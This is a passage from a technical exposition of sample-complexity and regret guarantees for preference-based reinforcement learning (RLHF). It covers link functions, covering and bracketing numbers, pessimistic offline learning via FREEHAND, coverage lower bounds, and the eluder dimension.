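# Guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning with general and neural reward classes

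## Reward learning from comparisons and what its guarantees promise

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour but people can pick the better of two attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that gives every action a number, and searches for behaviour with a high total. Preference-based methods instead infer a reward function from people's comparisons and then optimize the system's behaviour against it. People who train language models mostly call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the broader term, since it also includes ratings, corrections and other kinds of feedback.

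Theorists study how many comparisons a learner needs before its behaviour is provably close to the best possible, and how much reward it loses while learning.

### A single comparison

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The judge preferred GPT-4's answer. The data point consists only of the prompt, the two responses and one bit that records which response the judge preferred. It doesn't record how strong the preference was, or whether the reason was the answer's accuracy, length or caution.

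In games and robotics, judges compare two trajectories, which are records of the system's states and actions over $H$ steps. At each step, the system takes an action and moves to a new state. A language model answering a prompt is the case $H=1$, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the single action. Theorists call this one-step problem a contextual bandit. One can also treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. But the current state and token then determine the next state, so there are no unknown dynamics to explore. Kaufmann and colleagues give this as the main appeal of the one-step view.

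### From bits to a reward

Write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The standard models treat the judge's answer as random, with a probability that depends only on the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big).$$

The increasing function $\sigma$, called the link function, equals one half at zero, so the judge is equally likely to choose either of two equally good responses. The Bradley–Terry model (1952) uses the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Under this model, a response with a reward one unit higher than the other's wins 73% of the time. With a lead of two units it wins 88% of the time, and with five units, 99.3%.

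Given $n$ comparisons, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, reward-model training looks for the function that makes the observed answers most likely:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

A candidate that scores the Ramaphosa answer one unit above the Zuma answer gets $\log 0.73 \approx -0.31$ from that pair, while one that scores it a unit below gets $-1.31$. Liu and colleagues describe the usual way to run this search, which is to replace a pretrained language model's output layer with a head that produces a single number, then train all the weights together on small batches of comparisons.

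The formula depends only on reward differences, so adding 7 to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. If judges only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt also leaves it unchanged. These shifts don't affect the choice of policy (a rule that assigns responses to prompts), because they change every policy's value by the same amount. But since the likelihood is the same for any choice of constants, a reward model's absolute scores have no meaning, and neither do comparisons of its scores between prompts.

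How much a judge's answer reveals depends on the slope of the link. With the logistic link, the better response wins 99.3% of the time when the rewards differ by five units and 99.75% when they differ by six, so telling five from six takes a great many comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, therefore assume that the learner knows the link and that its slope is at least some $\alpha > 0$ over the whole range of possible differences. In their theorem, the number of questions to the human grows as $1/\alpha^2$. The logistic link's slope is 0.20 at a difference of 1 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so widening the range from 1 to 5 multiplies $1/\alpha^2$ by about 870.

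They also prove that the assumption cannot simply go. If the link is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to identify even when there are only two possible links. The same happens when the link is a step, which is odd at first sight, since a step describes a judge who always picks the better option. But a perfect judge reveals only the order of the outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, $x$ and 1, and the learner must choose between $x$ for certain and a coin flip between the other two. The right choice depends on whether $x$ exceeds one half, and the perfect judge gives identical answers for $x=0.4$ and $x=0.6$. A noisy judge would slip more often on close pairs, and the learner could read the distances off the slips. (When the learner simply picks one response to one prompt and chance plays no part, the order is enough.)

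### What the theorems promise

Every guarantee starts from a reward class, the set of candidate reward functions from which the learner picks. For example, the functions that one neural network can represent with different weights form a reward class. Nearly every theorem assumes realizability, which means that the class contains the true reward. Kaufmann and colleagues list realizability and bounded rewards as the field's two standard assumptions. Realizability is a strong assumption because it fails for every reward class when judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, since no three reward values can reproduce that cycle.

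Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Some theorems bound the sample complexity, the number of data points after which the learner outputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of $J(\pi^*)$. Others bound the regret over $T$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big),$$

which counts everything lost while learning. The two are close relatives. A regret of $C\sqrt{T}$ means an average loss of $C/\sqrt{T}$ per round, so an average loss of $\varepsilon$ takes about $(C/\varepsilon)^2$ rounds, and halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as many. Wang and colleagues also count interactions with the environment separately from questions to the human, which is sensible when a simulator is cheap and a judge is not.

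How the comparisons are collected matters as much as how many there are. An offline learner works from a fixed set of comparisons, while an online learner repeatedly chooses which responses to have compared and sees each result before choosing again. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) illustrates the difference with a doctor who observes only the effect of the prescribed treatment, so each decision affects what the doctor can learn later.

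An offline learner cannot fill gaps in its data, so its guarantee has to include a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data cover the policy it is trying to match. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest ratio of the probability that the best policy gives a response to the probability that the data-collecting policy gave it. If the best policy always chooses a response that the data-collecting policy chose one time in 200, the coefficient is at least 200.

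### The price of many candidates

If a reward class contains only one function, estimating how often that function agrees with the judges is an ordinary polling problem. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, the agreement rate on $n$ comparisons differs from the true rate by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Thus 738 comparisons are enough to estimate the true rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

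Now let there be 1,000 candidates, and let the learner choose whichever agreed best with the data. The polling bound no longer covers the winner, because the learner picked it after looking, and among 1,000 candidates a few will have been lucky. The repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of the 1,000 polls goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, or $2000\,e^{-2nt^2}$. Requiring this to stay below $\delta$, for a class of $N$ candidates, gives

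$$n = \frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

With the same tolerance and confidence, 1,000 candidates require 2,120 comparisons and a million require 3,501. Each further factor of 1,000 adds about 1,382 comparisons, because the number required depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. The actual theorems use likelihoods or squared errors instead of agreement rates, but their $\log N$ arises in the same way. For example, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a regret bound for a finite class that includes a factor $\log(NT/\delta)$.

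A network whose weights can take any real value gives an infinite class, so $\log N$ is infinite too. Most of those functions are nearly copies of one another, however, so a finite set can approximate the whole class. The covering number is the size of the smallest set of functions such that every member of the class lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of one of them at every input. The union bound gives a guarantee for this finite set, which extends to the rest of the class with a small added error. The logarithm of the covering number then replaces $\log N$. (Offline analyses often use the related bracketing number, which encloses functions between lower and upper bounds.) *A Reduction from Reinforcement Learning to No-Regret Online Learning* (2019) applies this method to sets in a space of fixed dimension and warns that the covering number may be exponential in that dimension. According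 to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022), a ball of radius $R$ in $d$ dimensions has a covering number of at most $(1+2R/\epsilon)^d$, whose logarithm, $d\log(1+2R/\epsilon)$, grows only linearly in $d$ for fixed $R$ and $\epsilon$.

Two simple reward classes are useful for comparison. When the reward is linear in $d$ fixed features, the log covering number is of order $d$. For this class, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) show in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that the maximum-likelihood estimate has error of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ in the directions represented in the comparison data. When the reward is a table with a free entry for every pairing of $S$ prompts and $A$ responses, Ji and colleagues put the log covering number at order $SA$, up to logarithmic factors.

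The table does not work for text, because almost no prompt occurs twice. The linear class looks more promising, but it assumes fixed features. According to Liu and colleagues, the language model LLaMA 7B represents a prompt and response as 4,096 numbers. If the vector of those features and the vector of their weights both have length at most 1, the logarithm of the size of the smallest covering at distance 0.01 is at most $4096 \times \log 201 \approx 21{,}700$. The figure for the 1,000 candidates was 6.9, so this is large, but not absurd. Zhu and colleagues say in a footnote that they freeze the features for simplicity. In practice, people search over the whole network. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Zhu and colleagues use as their example of RLHF, allows further training of the features during reward learning.

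### Acting on an uncertain reward

After any finite number of comparisons, many reward functions in the class still fit the data about equally well, and these form the confidence set. The learner must still act, and the theory offers two classical ways to decide how.

Suppose response A has appeared in the data hundreds of times, with an estimated reward between 0.65 and 0.75, while B has appeared twice and could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1. An optimistic learner judges each option by the most favourable reward in the confidence set and picks B. The learner gains if B is good, and if B is bad, the next comparison will probably reveal it and shrink the confidence set. Optimism therefore suits online data, where mistakes produce useful information. A pessimistic learner judges each option by the least favourable reward and picks A, which suits offline data because no later comparison will correct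 an error about B.

In offline learning, a policy optimized for the single best-fitting reward can perform badly. Zhu and colleagues construct linear problems in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward falls short of the optimal policy by at least 0.1 in expectation, however many comparisons it has. Under the same coverage assumption, the shortfall of a pessimistic version shrinks as $\sqrt{d/n}$. The first policy can fail by choosing a rare response that won its few comparisons by luck, an error that pessimism guards against. Foster and Rakhlin show that optimism can also fail for general function classes. Wu and colleagues prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate is good enough without either adjustment when the objective penalizes moving away from a reference policy, as it usually does in language-model training.

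### Larger classes, and the open question

Until about 2021, guarantees for preference-based learning covered finite sets of states and actions, in some cases with preferences linear in known features. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gave the first result for general function classes. In 2023, Wang and colleagues extended the theory for online learning, and Zhan and colleagues extended it for offline data.

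These newer theorems hold for neural networks in the sense that nothing in them excludes neural networks. What they deliver depends on numbers that the theorems leave open. In the summary of Kaufmann and colleagues, the part of Chen and colleagues' regret that comes from learning the human's preferences is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\sqrt{d_E \cdot \log \mathcal{N} \cdot T},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a covering number and $d_E$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of inputs can keep surprising a learner that has fitted all the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues measure loss in winning probabilities, so the regret over $T$ rounds can never exceed $T$ anyway. The bound improves on that only once $T$ is larger than $d_E \log \mathcal{N}$; before then it is vacuous, no better than what holds without any data. With 4,096 frozen features both factors are of order 4,096,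 and even ignoring constants and logarithms the bound starts to bite after some 17 million comparisons. Whether $d_E$ and $\log \mathcal{N}$ take useful values for the networks people actually train, with every weight free to move, is the question on which the practical worth of these guarantees turns.

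## Likelihood confidence sets and bracketing numbers in offline learning

An offline learner doesn't choose what to compare, so its guarantees depend on the size of the reward class and how well the data cover the policy the learner is trying to match, rather than on the eluder dimension. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved the first guarantee of this kind for general reward classes, using an algorithm called FREEHAND.

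### From comparisons to a policy

FREEHAND starts from $N$ comparisons. Each pairs a trajectory $\tau^0$ drawn from a distribution $\mu_0$ with a trajectory $\tau^1$ drawn from $\mu_1$, and the label $o$ is 1 if the judge prefers $\tau^1$. (The two distributions can be the same, as when one language model writes both responses.) A candidate reward $r$ assigns each whole trajectory a number between 0 and $r_{\max}$, which need not be a sum of per-step rewards. This suits text, where a judge reacts to the response as a whole. But the best next action may then depend on everything that came before, so FREEHAND searches over policies that use the entire history.

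Through the link function, each candidate gives a probability to each answer: $P_r(o=1 \mid \tau^0,\tau^1) = \sigma(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0))$. Write $\ell(r)$ for the log-likelihood of all $N$ answers under $r$. FREEHAND first finds the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$. It then keeps every member of the reward class $\mathcal{G}$ whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{ r \in \mathcal{G} : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta \}.$$

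With a slack of 10, a candidate can make the observed answers 22,000 times less probable than $\hat r$ does and still stay in the set. Finally, FREEHAND returns the policy that does best under the least favourable reward in the set,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \big( J(\pi; r) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\rm ref}}[r(\tau)] \big),$$

where $J(\pi;r)$ is the expected reward of $\pi$ under $r$, and $\mu_{\rm ref}$ is a fixed reference distribution over trajectories. This last step is computationally hard in general, and the theorem assumes that the learner can carry it out exactly.

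### Why rewards need a reference point

Comparisons carry information only about differences, so the overall level of the reward can vary freely within the confidence set. If the learner is pessimistic about raw rewards, this freedom does damage. Suppose one prompt has three responses, R, A and B, and the data only ever compare A with R. The reward class contains two functions:

| | R | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
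| $r_1$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $r_2$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both candidates put A 0.3 above R, so they give every observed answer the same probability, and no amount of this data can distinguish them. Suppose $r_1$ is the true reward. A learner that scores each response by its lowest raw reward gives A 0.3 and B 0.4, picks B, and loses 0.3. A's score is low only because the overall level of $r_2$ is low, and the comparisons provide no information about that level. If the learner first subtracts the reward of R, A scores 0.3 under both candidates, while B scores 0 under $r_1$ and 0.4 under $r_2$. B's lowest score is then 0, so the learner picks A.

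Zhu and colleagues encountered the same problem with linear rewards. Their example has one prompt and two responses with feature vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The vectors differ only in the second feature, so comparisons give no information about the weight on the first. Without regularization, the uncertainty about a raw reward is infinite. Subtracting the second vector from both reduces the corresponding term in their bound to at most 1.

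Zhan and colleagues recommend using $\mu_1$, one of the two distributions that generated the data, as the reference. A policy that reproduces the reference has a lead of exactly zero under every reward, so the policy that FREEHAND picks has a worst-case lead of at least zero. If the true reward is in the confidence set, the new policy is at least as good as the one that produced $\mu_1$.

### Keeping the true reward in the set

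Everything rests on choosing the slack so that the true reward stays in. Start with a finite class of $K$ candidates and look at the likelihood ratio between a candidate $r$ and the truth $r^*$. On a single comparison, its average under the true answer probabilities is

$$\sum_{o} P_{r^*}(o)\,\frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r^*}(o)} = \sum_o P_r(o) = 1.$$

The ratio over $N$ independent comparisons is a product of such terms, so its average is also 1. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average 1 exceeds $K/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/K$. By a union bound over the $K$ candidates, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the truth's by more than $\log(K/\delta)$. This margin does not depend on $N$, and for 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence it is 9.9.

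With a slack of 9.9, the confidence set excludes large errors after far fewer comparisons than small ones. Suppose one response in a pair is truly one unit better than the other. A candidate that rates it one unit worse loses an average of 0.46 in log-likelihood per comparison relative to the true reward, so it leaves the set after about 22 comparisons of such pairs. A candidate that has the order right but puts the lead at 1.2 units loses an average of only 0.0038 per comparison, so it stays in the set for about 2,600 comparisons.

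For an infinite class, one would like to replace the candidates with a finite cover. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains that this replacement must let the proof control the likelihood over the whole class at once, so distinguishing the truth from each alternative separately isn't enough. An ordinary cover is poorly suited to this because the logarithm is very steep near zero. Suppose a candidate assigns probability 0.011 to the judge's answer, while its neighbour in a cover at distance 0.01 assigns 0.001. The two functions are close, but their log-likelihoods differ by 2.4 on this one comparison. If the neighbour assigned zero, the difference would be infinite.

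A bracket avoids this problem by bounding the candidate's preference probabilities, rather than its rewards, from below and above. For Zhan and colleagues, an $\epsilon$-bracket is a pair of functions $g^1 \le g^2$. For every pair of trajectories, each function assigns a value to both possible answers, and the gaps between the functions at the two answers sum to at most $\epsilon$. The bracket contains $r$ if $g^1 \le P_r \le g^2$ everywhere. The bracketing number $\mathcal{N}_{[\,]}(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of $\epsilon$-brackets that together contain every member of the class.

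For the proof only the upper function matters. A candidate's likelihood can never exceed that of the upper function of its bracket, however small the probabilities get. The upper function is not quite a probability distribution, since its values at the two answers can add up to $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 1/N$, the average likelihood ratio over all $N$ comparisons is therefore at most $(1+1/N)^N$, which is less than $e$. The rest of the argument goes through as before, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ no candidate in the infinite class beats the truth by more than

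$$1 + \log\frac{\mathcal{N}_{[\,]}(1/N)}{\delta}.$$

The slack in the theorem depends on the bracketing number through $\zeta = c_{\rm MLE}\log(\mathcal{N}_{[\,]}(1/N)/\delta)$, where $c_{\rm MLE}$ is a universal constant. With bounded rewards and a logistic link, the probabilities are bounded away from zero, so a very fine ordinary cover would also work. Brackets don't require this lower bound, and *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) uses them to analyse maximum likelihood when likelihood ratios are unbounded.

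### Why the survivors predict well

A set that never loses the truth is easy to build, since the whole class is one. The other half of the proof shows that whatever stays in the set predicts the judge's answers almost as the truth does. The trick is to take the square root of the likelihood ratio. On one comparison, its average is

$$\sum_o \sqrt{P_r(o)\,P_{r^*}(o)} = 1 - h^2,$$

where $h^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, is zero only when the two predictions agree. For a candidate that predicts 27% where the truth is 73%, the average is 0.887. Over 100 such comparisons it falls to 0.887 to the hundredth power, about six in a million. So a candidate that predicts badly can keep up with the truth only through an extraordinary coincidence, and Markov's inequality with the union bound rules that out for all candidates together.

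*The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023) carries out this argument with the upper functions of the brackets. *Optimistic MLE* (2022) proves both halves for a learner that collects its data as it goes. Zhan and colleagues take the second half from this line of work and obtain, for every $r$ in the confidence set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\Big[\big\|P_r(\cdot\mid\tau^0,\tau^1) - P_{r^*}(\cdot\mid\tau^0,\tau^1)\big\|_1^2\Big] \le \frac{c\,\log(\mathcal{N}_{[\,]}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}.$$

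The average runs over pairs like those in the data. On other pairs, survivors may disagree with the truth as much as they like.

### Brackets cost little more than covers

For general probability models, bracketing numbers can be much larger than covering numbers, but preferences are an easier case because there are only two possible answers. Given a cover of the preference probabilities at distance $\epsilon/4$, we can lower and raise each member by $\epsilon/4$ at both answers. The gap is then $\epsilon/2$ at each answer and $\epsilon$ in total, so each member gives one valid $\epsilon$-bracket. If the model instead predicted the next of 1,000 states, the same widening would give a total gap of $500\epsilon$, so the original cover would need to be far finer.

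A cover of the reward class also bounds the bracketing number. If two rewards differ by at most $\epsilon/2$ on every trajectory, their reward gaps between any two trajectories differ by at most $\epsilon$. The logistic link has slope at most $1/4$, so the preference probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon/4$. The bracketing number at $\epsilon$ is therefore at most the covering number of the reward class at $\epsilon/2$, and any bound on the covering number of a network can be substituted directly into FREEHAND's theorem.

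### The theorem

To get from good predictions to a good policy, the proof first converts errors in probability into errors in reward. Where the link is flat, a small error in probability can hide a large error in reward. The conversion factor is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{\min_{|x|\le r_{\max}} \sigma'(x)},$$

the reciprocal of the smallest slope that Wang and colleagues called $\alpha$.

Let $\pi_{\rm tar}$ be the policy to match, which may be the optimal one, and call $J(\pi;r)-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\rm ref}}[r]$ the lead of $\pi$ under $r$. FREEHAND is pessimistic and chooses the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest worst-case lead across rewards in the confidence set, so this worst-case lead is at least that of $\pi_{\rm tar}$. The true reward is in the set, so the true lead of $\hat\pi$ is at least its worst-case lead. The shortfall of $\hat\pi$ relative to $\pi_{\rm tar}$ is therefore at most the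 amount by which some reward in the set underrates the lead of $\pi_{\rm tar}$. Overrating another policy would mislead a learner that trusted $\hat r$ alone, but it does not affect this bound.

What remains is to bound how far a survivor can underrate the target, given that it is accurate on the data. Write $\Delta_r(\tau^0,\tau^1) = r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)$. The concentrability coefficient of Zhan and colleagues is

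$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\pi_{\rm tar},\,\tau^1\sim\mu_{\rm ref}}\big[\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau^0\sim\mu_0,\,\tau^1\sim\mu_1}\big[(\Delta_{r^*}-\Delta_r)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which $r$ underestimates the target's lead, and the denominator is the typical error of $r$ on pairs from the data. In the example with three responses, suppose $r_2$ is the true reward and B is the target. Then $r_1$ fits the data perfectly but underestimates B's lead by 0.4, so the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee of matching B.

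Putting the pieces together, if the class contains the true reward and all rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi_{\rm tar}) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{c\;C_r^2\;\kappa^2\;\log(\mathcal{N}_{[\,]}(1/N)/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, the number of comparisons is therefore of order

$$N \approx \frac{C_r^2\,\kappa^2\,\log(\mathcal{N}_{[\,]}(1/N)/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

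The sample complexity bound depends on coverage through $C_r$, on the slope of the link function through $\kappa$, on the size of the class through the logarithm of the bracketing number, and on accuracy through $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The factor $\kappa$ enters squared, the same dependence on the slope as in Wang and colleagues' result. In tasks that pay a reward at every step, $r_{\max}$ can grow with the number of steps $H$, and then $\kappa$ grows exponentially in $H$. To avoid this, Zhan and colleagues have judges compare two single actions by how well things would go if the system acted optimally afterwards. The relevant range is then that of the advantages, the differences between an action's value and the best action's value, which can stay small in long tasks. If the best action also leads every other by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons grows only as $1/\varepsilon$. However,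 judges have to know what optimal play would look like after each action, which is hard for a person watching a robot.

### How much coverage a learner needs

With $\mu_1$ as the reference, $C_r$ is at most $\sqrt{C_{\rm tr}}$, where $C_{\rm tr}$ is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability under $\mu_0$. This is the ratio that Ji and colleagues use, taken over whole trajectories. Since the theorem squares $C_r$, the number of comparisons needed grows at most in proportion to $C_{\rm tr}$. For the class of all functions, this bound is tight in the worst case. A more structured class can have a much smaller $C_r$, because a candidate that is wrong about one response must also be wrong about similar ones in the data.

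Ordinary offline reinforcement learning often needs only a weaker condition, which applies to each step separately. Its coefficient $C_{\rm st}$ is the largest ratio, over steps, states and actions, between the probability that the target takes the action in that state at that step and the probability that the data do. If the data come from a coin flip between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the target always takes the first action, $C_{\rm st}$ is 2 while $C_{\rm tr}$ is $2^{20}$, about a million. This is exactly the general gap that Zhan and colleagues state, $C$ against $C^H$, although the example in their own proof has an infinite $C_{\rm tr}$.

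They prove that, in general, no algorithm can succeed with per-step coverage alone. Their counterexample has one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and only the last two steps matter. Half of the trajectories in the data end in $b,a$ and half end in $a,b$, so per-step coverage is good, with $C_{\rm st}=2$. One candidate reward gives 1 for each $a$ in the last two steps, and the other gives 1 for each $b$. Every trajectory in the data has total reward 1 under both candidates, so the comparisons are noise and can't distinguish them. The best policy plays $a,a$ under the first reward and $b,b$ under the second, for a value of 2. Any policy's values under the two rewards sum to 2, so any learner loses at least 1 on one of the two problems, regardless of the number of comparisons.

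A second lower bound shows that the dependence on $C_{\rm tr}$ is right even when $C_{\rm tr}$ is finite. Suppose one trajectory appears with probability $1/C$ and is worth either slightly more or slightly less than the common alternative. Pairs that contain both trajectories make up roughly $2/C$ of the data, so the learner cannot detect a difference much smaller than $\sqrt{C/N}$ and loses about that much by guessing which trajectory is better. FREEHAND's guarantee matches this dependence on $C_{\rm tr}$ and $N$ up to logarithmic factors.

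In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study rewards that are sums of step rewards between 0 and 1. From trajectory comparisons, they get a loss of order $H^2\sqrt{C_{\rm st}/N}$, times constants that depend on the preference model. This result is consistent with the counterexample because they assume that all trajectories come from one policy that chooses each action from the current state alone. In the counterexample, the last action depends on the one before it, which keeps $a,a$ and $b,b$ out of the data. A policy without memory would produce all four endings, and comparisons between them would reveal the reward. Ren and Xie's proof also needs Bellman completeness, a demanding assumption that the class of value functions contains, at least approximately, the result of every one-step update under every candidate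 reward.

The guarantee also depends on the reward being a sum over steps. When a trajectory counts as a success only if every step succeeds, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories despite good per-step coverage, even if it observes outcomes instead of comparisons. The per-step condition offers no advantage for language models. If each token is an action and the state is the text so far, the last state and token together contain the whole response, so $C_{\rm st}$ is at least as large as $C_{\rm tr}$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound in terms of coverage and dimension for every method that relies only on comparisons of responses from a fixed base policy. If another language model wrote the responses, the relevant coverage is how well that model's responses cover the target.

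### An example with ten features

For linear rewards $r(\tau)=\langle\phi(\tau),\theta\rangle$, with feature vectors of length at most $R$ and weight vectors of length at most $B$, Zhan and colleagues show that $\log\mathcal{N}_{[\,]}(\epsilon)$ is of order $d\log(BR/\epsilon)$. The covering argument above gives an explicit version, $d\log(1+4BR/\epsilon)$. For these rewards, the concentrability coefficient is at most the length of the average feature difference between target and reference, measured in a norm that gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little.

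Suppose $d=10$, $B=R=1$, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the confidence level is 95%. Suppose also that the feature differences in the data have length 1 and are spread evenly over the ten directions, and that the average feature vectors of the target and the reference differ by a vector of length 1. Then $C_r^2$ is at most 10 and $\kappa^2$ is 26. Zhan and colleagues don't give the universal constant, so this example uses 1. For a shortfall of at most 0.1, the formula gives about 4.4 million comparisons, with a logarithmic factor of 170 at that sample size.

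Most of that logarithm is an artefact of the general method. Zhu and colleagues exploit the linear structure directly and replace it with $d+\log(1/\delta)$, which is 13 here. The same calculation then gives about 340,000. They also prove that no offline learner can improve on the dependence on $d$ and coverage by more than a constant factor. Poor coverage can have a larger effect than the logarithm. Both figures rise a hundredfold if the target differs from the reference along a direction that holds 0.1% of the variation in the data instead of 10%.

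### When the dynamics are unknown too

So far the learner has known how actions lead to new states, so it could compute the value of any policy under any candidate reward. These transitions are known for language models, but not for robots or patients. Zhan and colleagues extend FREEHAND to unknown transitions by building a likelihood confidence set for the transition probabilities at each step, as for rewards. The planning step then takes the minimum over rewards and transitions together. The guarantee gains a second term, proportional to $H r_{\max}$, with its own bracketing number and coverage coefficient. For this term, per-step coverage is enough, even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory.

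Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use separate error terms for the two kinds of data. The transition term shrinks with the number of recorded transitions, and the reward term with the number of comparisons. More comparisons therefore don't reduce errors in the dynamics, and Pace and colleagues don't aim for a loss below the one that remains when the true reward is known.

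Their theorem sets the widths of both confidence sets using bracketing numbers, as FREEHAND's does, but their algorithm treats the widths as hyperparameters to tune. Anyone who trains a neural reward model must also choose between deriving the width and tuning it. With ten features, the derived width is about 170 in total over 4.4 million comparisons. For a transformer, deriving it requires a bound on the network's covering number. Practitioners who want pessimism usually train a few reward models instead and take the lowest score.

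## The eluder dimension and regret in online learning

Because an online learner chooses its own comparisons, its guarantee contains no concentrability coefficient. It instead incurs regret during learning, since a response it tries out of uncertainty may turn out to be bad. The regret depends on the number of times this can happen before the data resolve the uncertainty. Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced the eluder dimension in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* to measure this number, which the size of the class doesn't determine.

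### Definition

Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of functions on some set of inputs, and fix a tolerance $\epsilon > 0$. An input $x$ is $\epsilon$-independent of the earlier inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if $\mathcal{F}$ contains two functions $f$ and $g$ with

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\big)^2} \le \epsilon \qquad\text{but}\qquad |f(x)-g(x)| > \epsilon.$$

An input $x$ is $\epsilon$-independent of the earlier inputs if some pair of functions $f, g \in \mathcal{F}$ nearly agree on those inputs but disagree at $x$. Otherwise, $x$ is $\epsilon$-dependent on them, meaning that any two functions that nearly agree on the earlier inputs also nearly agree at $x$. The eluder dimension $\dim_E(\mathcal{F},\epsilon)$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is $\epsilon'$-independent of its predecessors, for one fixed $\epsilon' \ge \epsilon$.

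No input can appear twice in such a sequence. If one did, the sum over earlier inputs would already include the squared difference at that input, so any two functions that pass the first test would fail the second. The eluder dimension is therefore at most the number of inputs, which is $SA$ for a table with $S$ prompts and $A$ responses.

### Linear functions in the plane

Let the inputs be vectors of length at most 1 in the plane, and the candidates be $f_\theta(x)=\langle\theta,x\rangle$ with $\theta$ of length at most 1. Two candidates that agree at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ agree everywhere, so if the definition required exact agreement, the longest sequence would have two inputs.

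A positive tolerance allows longer sequences, because short inputs constrain the parameters only weakly. With $\epsilon=0.01$, a sequence along the first axis can start with an input slightly longer than 0.005, since the parameter vectors of two candidates can be 2 apart and the candidates can then differ by more than 0.01 at this input. Each later input on this axis is independent of the earlier ones if its squared length exceeds the sum of theirs. The squared lengths can thus roughly double from step to step, and 17 inputs fit before the length passes 1. Another 17 fit along the second axis, so the eluder dimension is at least 34.

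For an upper bound, collect the inputs in the matrix $V_n = \tfrac{\epsilon^2}{4} I + \sum_{i\le n} x_i x_i^\top$. If the next input $x$ is independent of them, two parameter vectors differ by some $w$ with length at most 2, $\sum_i \langle w,x_i\rangle^2 \le \epsilon^2$ and $|\langle w,x\rangle|>\epsilon$. Then $w^\top V_n w \le 2\epsilon^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $x^\top V_n^{-1}x > \tfrac12$. Adding $x$ multiplies the determinant of $V_n$ by $1+x^\top V_n^{-1}x$, which is more than 1.5. But the determinant starts at $(\epsilon^2/4)^2$ and is at most $(\epsilon^2/4+n/2)^2$ after $n$ inputs, so

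$$1.5^{\,n} < \left(1+\frac{2n}{\epsilon^2}\right)^2.$$

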